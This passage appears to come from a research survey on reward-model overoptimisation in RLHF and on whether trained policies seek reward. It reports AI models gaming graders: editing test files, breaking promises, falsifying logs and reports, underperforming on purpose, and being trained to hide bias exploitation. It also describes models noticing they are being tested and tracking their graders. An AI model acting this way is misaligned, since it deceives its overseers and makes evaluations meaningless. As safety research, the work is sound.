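The closest match to the original setting is one where a developer trains policies against several reward models and keeps the reward model whose policy behaves best. That choice is evidence of what the developer wants on the prompts tested, but it gives little evidence of how the reward model will score anything else.

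### Collecting comparisons on the current policy's answers

The most direct remedy for outdated comparisons is to collect new ones. In *iterated RLHF*, developers sample pairs of answers from the current policy, ask raters to compare them, retrain the reward model, and then train the policy again. Bai and colleagues did this partly to improve the reward model's calibration at high scores.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four such rounds with a gold reward model in place of raters. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts.

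In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had drifted about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high drift, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Most methods gained little after the third round, though, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Within every round, the new labels brought the proxy and gold scores closer together at first, but the scores separated again as the policy moved beyond the answers in the newest comparisons.

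Training on the comparisons from every round worked best. Training on only the newest comparisons worked worst, and training on a fixed-size sample from all rounds worked only slightly better, which suggests that old comparisons helped mainly by increasing the amount of data.

Developers could also try to correct old comparisons by giving more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to produce. The usual weight is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. This works when the policy has changed only a little, but soon fails as the change grows. At a divergence of 10 nats, an answer typical of the new policy is roughly $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times more likely than under the old policy. A few old comparisons would carry nearly all the weight, and most of the new policy's answers would be unlike any in the old data.

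Averaging the scores or weights of reward models from different rounds worked no better than using the latest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, however, averaging the scores or taking the minimum did nearly as well as keeping all the data.

Restarting from the original policy each round was the safest choice. Policies that continued from the previous round kept the bad behavior they had learned, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a point between the previous round's initial and final weights led to steady improvement, but it couldn't repair policies that had already deteriorated badly. A better reward model doesn't necessarily undo the damage of a worse one, perhaps because the policy no longer produces enough varied answers to learn from.

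The models were small, and the gold reward model was a perfectly consistent rater. Human raters who share a liking for long or flattering answers would favour them in every round, so repeated labelling would confirm the error instead of correcting it. Using the policy's own answers for the comparisons also carries a risk. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that a policy's biases can enter the comparisons through its answers, and that training can then amplify them.

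### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Raters have time for only a limited number of comparisons in each round, so it helps to choose the pairs that will improve the reward model most. A predicted preference of 50% is not enough to identify those pairs. Suppose a developer has many plausible reward models. On one pair, all of them predict that 50% of raters will prefer the first answer. On another, half predict 95% and half predict 5%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, but a rater's choice on the second pair would give the developer a good deal of evidence about which reward models are right, while a choice on the first would give none.

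The *expected information gain* captures this difference. It is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the separate predictions:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]\big)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big]$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the prediction of the reward model with weights $\theta$, and $H$ is the entropy in bits. The gain is 0 for the pair where every reward model predicts 50%, and 0.71 bits for the other pair.

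Zhou and Biyik make this computationally feasible without training a separate network for every plausible reward model. They keep a probability distribution over a small number of directions in which the weights can vary, and update it after each comparison. They can then draw any number of reward models from it. In simulated control tasks, their method learned from comparisons at least as efficiently as ensembles and three other alternatives, and its predictions were at least as well calibrated. The policies it produced were only about as good as those from the other methods. The approach depends on a realistic spread of plausible reward models. If all of them share an error, the information gain will be low for the pairs that would expose it.

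### Updating the reward model without new labels

Some methods try to keep the reward model up to date without collecting more human feedback. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called R2M, which uses the policy's hidden states. When the policy produces an answer, the system stores the hidden states from its last layer. An attention module, which learns which parts of a sequence to draw on, condenses them into a single vector and mixes it with the reward model's own hidden state. The policy's vector gets more weight in this mixture as training proceeds.

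After each policy update, the system also updates the reward model's attention module and the head that outputs the score, and leaves the rest fixed. For training pairs, it treats the highest-scoring answers to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. As training goes on, the answers to a prompt become more alike and their scores bunch together, so a second term in the loss widens the differences between scores.

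Huang and colleagues tested R2M with RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. The chat results below are length-corrected win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark. The summarization results come from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy.

| Reward model during training | Chat | Summaries |
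|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Updated head only, on the reward model's own rankings | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Policy's hidden states added, no updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The hidden states seem to carry useful information, since replacing them with random noise lowered the chat result to 25.4%. The reward model also became more accurate after training alongside the Llama policy. It correctly ranked 78.6% of held-out pairs from the public dataset UltraFeedback, compared with 72.3% for the original.

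However, R2M adds no new human judgements. If a flawed answer gets the highest score, the update treats it as the preferred one and tends to raise its score further. The second row of the table shows that learning from its own rankings can make a reward model worse, since the win rate on summaries fell by more than 8 points. R2M avoided that decline in these tests, but its training pairs can reinforce errors in the same way. Training can also raise the score in a new way, by favouring hidden states in the policy that the reward model happens to rate highly. The higher rewards that Huang and colleagues also report during training are therefore weak evidence that the answers improved.

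### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

Developers can look for errors in the reward model before policy training exposes them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to guide this search. REFORM needs one policy that writes good answers and another, trained on reversed preferences, that writes bad ones.

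To find a good answer that the reward model underrates, the system builds an answer one token at a time. At each step it considers only the tokens that are most likely under the good policy, and it favours those that lower the reward model's score. To find a bad answer that the reward model overrates, it uses the bad policy's most likely tokens and favours those that raise the score. It keeps a new good answer only if it scores below the rejected answer in the original pair, and a new bad answer only if it scores above the preferred one.

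Pathmanathan and Huang ran this search on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work had found to be especially influential. They then added the mistakes they found, correctly labelled, to the training set and retrained the reward model. For Anthropic's data, this increased the training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. Another method, which creates extra pairs by recombining existing answers, used 340,296 pairs.

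Reward models trained with REFORM were tested on answers altered in four ways: added padding, repeated phrases, misspelled harmful words and harmful words in capitals. On average, REFORM reduced the loss of accuracy and did better than the rival method, though it did slightly worse on capitals. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a second safety dataset, but each test set had only 512 pairs, so these drops could be due to chance. Policies trained with the new reward models gave answers that Gemini rated slightly less harmful, whether the method was best-of-16 sampling, PPO or DPO.

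The search can't find every failure or explain the ones it finds, and Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that the resulting reward model is robust in general. The method also labels each new answer according to which policy generated it. If the good policy generates a bad answer, a low score may be correct, and retraining would then introduce a new error into the reward model. GPT-4 and Gemini rated most of the generated answers as suitable, but Pathmanathan and Huang didn't have people check them before retraining. They suggest sending the discovered answers to raters, which would direct human effort to cases where the reward model is probably wrong.

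## Whether the trained policy aims at the score

A policy trained to produce high-scoring answers may or may not be trying to get a high score. The phrase "optimisation target" blurs this distinction because it can mean either the quantity that training increases or the outcome that the trained policy pursues when it chooses an answer.

A policy can learn to pursue something other than the score it was trained to increase. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. They add in a related account that the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and that the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Running right still increased the number of coins it collected.

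Training can cause overoptimisation just by reinforcing answers that the reward model overrates, so overoptimisation is not evidence that the policy aims at the score. A policy's implicit reward is not evidence either, since every policy has one.

The difference matters most outside training. A policy with a habit of flattery will flatter people in situations like those where flattery raised its score. A policy that aims at the score could look for errors in the reward model that training never exposed, and it might behave well only when it expects its answer to be scored.

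### Turner's argument

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues against assuming that reinforcement learning with policy gradient methods such as PPO produces policies that pursue reward. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and, when it can have only one, reliably chooses reward over completing the task. Such a chatbot would prefer a useless answer with a high score to a useful answer with a low one.

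In the policy gradient formula, the score appears only in the factor $r-b$, which sets the size and direction of a change to the weights. Turner describes this effect by saying that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". An ordinary language model policy receives the prompt and its own earlier tokens as input, but never the score, and the training algorithm changes its weights after the answer is finished.

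The next premise is that an update mostly strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's network is probably processing the trash and the can at the time, so training reinforces recognizing and collecting trash. It would reinforce reasoning about the button only if that reasoning was already active and contributed to the action. Turner argues that if the robot works in a blue room, there is no more reason to expect it to start out thinking about reward than about keeping the walls blue.

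Turner concludes from this that earning high reward doesn't show that a policy aims at reward. Training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for earning reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but people mostly pursue other things.

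Turner adds that a capable policy might actively avoid becoming a reward optimizer. A robot that cares about clearing trash could foresee that pressing its reward button would train it to press the button again, and that it would then clear less trash. This step assumes much more than the others, because the robot has to understand its own training and act to protect its current aims. A policy that understands its training that well could also use the knowledge to raise its reward.

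The argument shows that training can raise the reward without producing a policy that pursues it, but it doesn't show that policies that pursue reward are rare. Turner acknowledged that training on many kinds of task might reinforce reasoning about reward, since reward is common to all of them. Turner also had not yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, as RLHF for chatbots does.

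### Selection for policies that model the grader

In the comments on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, objected that there is a reason to expect gradient descent to favour reward-seeking. He argued that a policy that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, because reward and task completion never match perfectly. Lukas Finnveden applied the point to human feedback, arguing that a policy can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer people will rate highest.

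Suppose a reward model departs from the developers' intentions on 5% of prompts, and a policy that anticipates this gains 1 point on each of them. Its average advantage is only 0.05 points, but it has that advantage throughout training. The policy could get the same gain from a narrower change. If the reward model overrates length, a habit of writing long answers works as well as predicting what the reward model will score highly. Predicting the grader helps more when training involves many graders with different quirks, because one strategy can then replace many separate habits.

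Steve Byrnes replied in the same discussion that the order of learning also matters. Early in training, when reward and task completion coincide closely, the policy might come to value completing the task, or reward, or both. If it comes to value the task, it may later avoid experiences that would change that value. Other parts of the training method, such as regularisation, can also favour a policy that gets slightly less reward.

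*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) puts the rival predictions in one framework. A policy might pursue reward, follow a collection of context-dependent habits, or have an unrelated long-term goal, and any of these could lead to behaviour that reinforcement learning favours. *Physics of RL* singles out reward-seeking because reasoning aimed at reward fits whatever the environment rewards. Whether that reasoning emerges still depends on the starting model and the training set-up.

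Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that selection might favour a single general goal over a collection of habits because training on many tasks reinforces a widely useful pattern more often than a narrow one. This argument about which policies training is likely to find is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

Another objection is that a policy gradient method can train a network that itself learns from reward. An answer in the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives an example with two levers, where the left lever initially gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the rewards are swapped, until further training changes its weights. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input can learn to switch levers after perhaps five failures,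 without any change to its weights.

Policy gradient training produced both networks, but only the recurrent network's choices follow reward. So the training method alone doesn't determine what the trained policy aims at. The recurrent network can follow reward because it observes its rewards. A chatbot in ordinary RLHF doesn't receive the reward model's scores during a conversation, but a coding agent that runs tests and reads the results is closer to the recurrent network.

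### Reward hacking and Turner's later reply

Language models have since become known for *reward hacking*, such as writing code that passes the tests without doing what the user asked. Turner has replied that the term mixes up two kinds of behaviour. One is finding an unintended way to meet a specification, as when a model hardcodes the expected test results. The other is pursuing reward for its own sake, which might lead a model to overwrite its reward function or search for whatever input gets the highest score from its reward model.

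Turner thinks nearly all the observed cases are exploits of a specification. In an Anthropic experiment designed to lead Claude step by step towards editing its own reward function, Claude edited it in fewer than 1% of trials.

Turner has withdrawn one argument from the 2022 essay, which assumed that a network would learn about reward only after acquiring other aims. A pretrained language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce reasoning about reward from the start. Turner now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than before, but still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

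The reply leaves open an intermediate possibility. A policy could work out what its grader will accept and provide that, without tampering with the reward or caring about the score itself. Its behaviour would then depend on the grader instead of on what the developers want.

### Policies that training cannot tell apart

Three hypothetical policies are trained to comment on business plans. One gives the answer it expects to help the user most, another gives the answer it expects the reward model to score highest, and the third praises plans out of habit. If every plan in training is sound, and praise is both the most helpful and the highest-scoring answer, all three policies give the same answers and get the same scores.

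After training, a user submits a plan with a mistake in its cash-flow forecast. The reward model would score praise at 2 and an explanation of the mistake at 1.

| Policy | Sound plan | Flawed plan | Flawed plan, after the policy learns that the reward model now penalises undeserved praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to help the user | Praises it | Explains the mistake | Explains the mistake |
| Tries to get a high score | Praises it | Praises it | Explains the mistake |
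| Praises by habit | Praises it | Praises it | Praises it |

Researchers can use the flawed plan to tell which policy tries to help, but to separate score-seeking from habit, they have to change what the policy believes about the reward model. If flawed plans had appeared in training, the updates would have reinforced praise, and again researchers could not have told from the scores whether the policy was learning a habit or learning to predict the reward model.

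*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to very different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. In the example, the score-seeking policy behaves as well as the helpful one when the reward model is right and the policy knows it, but its behaviour is hard to predict when nobody knows what the policy believes about the reward model.

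### A model trained to exploit reward model biases

Marks and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a language model that exploits biases in reward models and hides this. Four teams then investigated the model in an "auditing game". In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and released the resulting model.

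The original training had three stages, which the replication follows with some changes:

1. The model learns from synthetic documents that describe 52 biases of reward models. The documents claim, for example, that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, or answers that end with a film recommendation. The biases are invented.
2. The model learns to act on the biases. Marks and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Sheshadri and colleagues used DPO, with pairs of answers that exploited more or fewer of the biases. Both teams left five biases out of this stage.
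3. The model learns to hide what it is doing. In the replication, Claude tried to extract confessions, and DPO then trained the model to prefer answers that concealed the objective.

To test generalisation, Sheshadri and colleagues wrote 100 prompts for each of ten biases, including the five they had left out of the second stage. DPO increased the model's exploitation of both the practised and the unpractised biases, and the concealment training didn't reverse this. One unpractised bias, quoted in *Diff Mining* (2026), is that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word. A habit learned from adding chocolate to recipes would not produce colour words in Spanish answers. The model seems to have learned something closer to "do what reward models favour" and combined it with its beliefs about what they favour.

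The model had still read about every bias in the first stage, so the experiment tests whether it acts on new beliefs about reward models, not whether it can discover biases that nobody has described. Fine-tuning on high-scoring answers alone generalised less well than DPO, so the training method affected whether the model learned the general rule.

Evidence from inside the network is suggestive too. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's hidden states into features. One feature activated when the model cited a country's population in brackets, added needless decimal places or recommended a film. It also activated when the model processed the documents about reward models. This suggests that the biases share a mechanism. But the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical text in the original Llama model, so it doesn't represent reward models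 alone.

Researchers have also tried to get the model to report its aim. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes language models describe behaviours they have learned. After 100 general questions, the replicated model had reported 16 of the 52 behaviours, but it never mentioned optimising for reward model scores. Perhaps the adapter couldn't get the model to report a more general aim because it had learned to report one behaviour per model. The result would also fit a model that had learned many separate behaviours with only a weak connection between them.

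*Diff Mining* looked for tokens to which the trained model assigns higher probability than the original model does. It found tokens related to at least a third of the biases, and "AI" was among the top tokens. Training on thousands of documents about AI reward models could by itself raise the probability of "AI", so the token's high rank is better evidence of what the documents were about than of what the model aims for.

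These experiments show that a language model can learn a general tendency to exploit the biases it believes reward models have. They don't show that ordinary RLHF produces this tendency, because the researchers gave the model those beliefs and then rewarded it for acting on them. In the replication, the reward came from a classifier that counted exploited biases, not from a reward model trained on human judgements.

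### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured *reward-seeking* to find out whether reinforcement learning produces this tendency without anyone intending it. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and changes its behaviour according to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, a set of tests, or a monitor that watches a deployed model.

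The team changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents, such as news articles and training manuals, written as though a claim were true. Putting the claim in a prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise it as a test. The documents described only what someone preferred or rewarded, never how AI models respond, so the models had no described behaviour to copy.

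Changing a single belief wasn't enough to show whether a model seeks reward. A model that learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, might switch to them from loops because it seeks reward or because it infers that users like them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted comprehensions after learning that EU law favored them, because it concluded that the leadership must support EU law.

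The team therefore trained two copies of each model with opposite pairs of beliefs. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the copies use comprehensions:

$$\text{gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Here $R$ is how often a feature $f$ appears, $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the opposing party, and $\neg f$ is the alternative to $f$. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that follows users has a negative gap.

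As a check, the team trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. On three other coding tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this to weak training and to the original model's lean towards the grader, but the result still makes small gaps hard to interpret.

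The main experiment used four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run that gave OpenAI's o3 its capabilities, before any safety training. It measured three aspects of coding style on 14 sets of tasks. Averaged over all the sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, so the later model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a test involving a broken promise, but mixed on two of the other main tests.

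The team then replaced coding style with honesty. In the broken-promise test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
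|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to its usual rate after learning that the grader rewards completion. Most of the change came from the opposite belief, which led it to keep its promise 91% of the time even though OpenAI's leadership demanded completion in the documents. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its usual rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, also showed a small gap between the two sets of documents at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

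**Models trained to reward-hack.** Redwood Research had separately trained two models on coding tasks where they could earn reward by editing the test files. After this training, the average shift towards the grader's preference for comprehensions or loops on short Python tasks rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have made both models more sensitive to the grader in general. Redwood had also noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to reward-hack more readily than Kimi K2.5, which is consistent with its larger shift.

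The 86-point figure covers one coding habit on one set of tasks. The same pattern appeared in most of the other tests, but Kimi K2.5 showed smaller or negative gaps on the broken-promise test.

It is unknown how far the results apply to reward models trained on human feedback. The documents described an automatic code grader, and Højmark and colleagues chose coding partly because it gives clear clues about what counts as success. A model can often predict what a unit test checks, but it is harder to predict what a pool of raters will prefer. But the team suggests that a chatbot trained by RLHF might be most aware of its grader in conversation, a setting the study didn't test.

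The evidence for growth during training also comes from a single run of one model family. Fine-tuning on the documents could have had side effects, and a model that shows no gap may have failed to recall its new beliefs during the task. Højmark and colleagues examined several alternative explanations for the rise in o3, including longer reasoning and better absorption of the documents, and found none adequate.

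### Models that reason about their graders

The o3 checkpoints also discussed graders openly in their *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while working out an answer. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model is given. In one test, a model had to give a safety board a copy of its private survey answers. It considered which answers would earn the most reward and wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation".

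Metagaming became more common during o3's capabilities training, both in alignment tests and in difficult engineering tasks. In the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model explicitly stated that the scenario was a test of alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on such tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same. Models also searched their environment for a grader more often.

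More reasoning about graders did not always mean worse behaviour. In the survey test, the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started. The later stages of training, including safety training, changed the pattern in different ways:

| Test | Metagaming before later training | Metagaming in deployed o3 | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions in deployed o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
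| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In another test, where the model could falsely claim to have finished an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. The large fall in the log test may have happened because the model learned to act honestly for the right reasons, or because it stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI could not yet tell which. In ordinary use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies it sampled.

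Chains of thought are imperfect evidence of whether a model aims at the score, because a model can mention a grader without acting on the thought, or act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found explicit reasoning about graders in 30–32% of transcripts from the o3 checkpoints, but actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

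Internal measurements can fill part of this gap. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is stronger evidence than a chain of thought because it shows that the representation affected what the model did, but it doesn't show why the model took the grader into account.

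### Reasons to satisfy a grader

A policy may track its grader because it values approval, because approval serves some other goal, or because in its experience the grader's verdict is the best available description of the task. Højmark and colleagues don't try to separate the first two motives, since both make behaviour depend on beliefs about the grader. They also contrast the grader with users, which weakens the third explanation but doesn't eliminate it, because a model trained almost entirely on automatically graded code might equate doing the task with passing the grader.

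Turner's definition of a reward optimizer depends instead on whether the policy chooses reward without task completion. A late o3 checkpoint came close to meeting it in an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, OpenAI's shorter account of the July 2026 study. The user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4. The researchers picked out this single example, and the model may have read the metadata as an instruction. Breaking a promise in order to finish a coding task is further from meeting Turner's definition, because the model completes the task and gets the reward.

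Redwood Research distinguishes several motives that could produce similar behavior during training. A policy might want high reward in the current episode, or it might want developers to keep it in use, whatever its reward. A *schemer* would seek high reward only as a means to some longer-term goal. All three would try to satisfy a competent reward model, but they could behave differently once doing so no longer served their goals.

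Redwood describes a way to separate them, which it calls an honest test. Developers put the model in an isolated environment, give it real control over its own weights and training, and truthfully tell it so. A model that cares only about current reward should set its reward to the maximum, even if developers then won't deploy it, but a model that wants to stay in use or has plans for later has a reason not to.

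The test works only if the model believes the offer, but the model has good reason to suspect that developers will interrupt it and train against whatever it does. If they do train against the result, the model may learn to distrust genuine offers instead of learning not to pursue reward.
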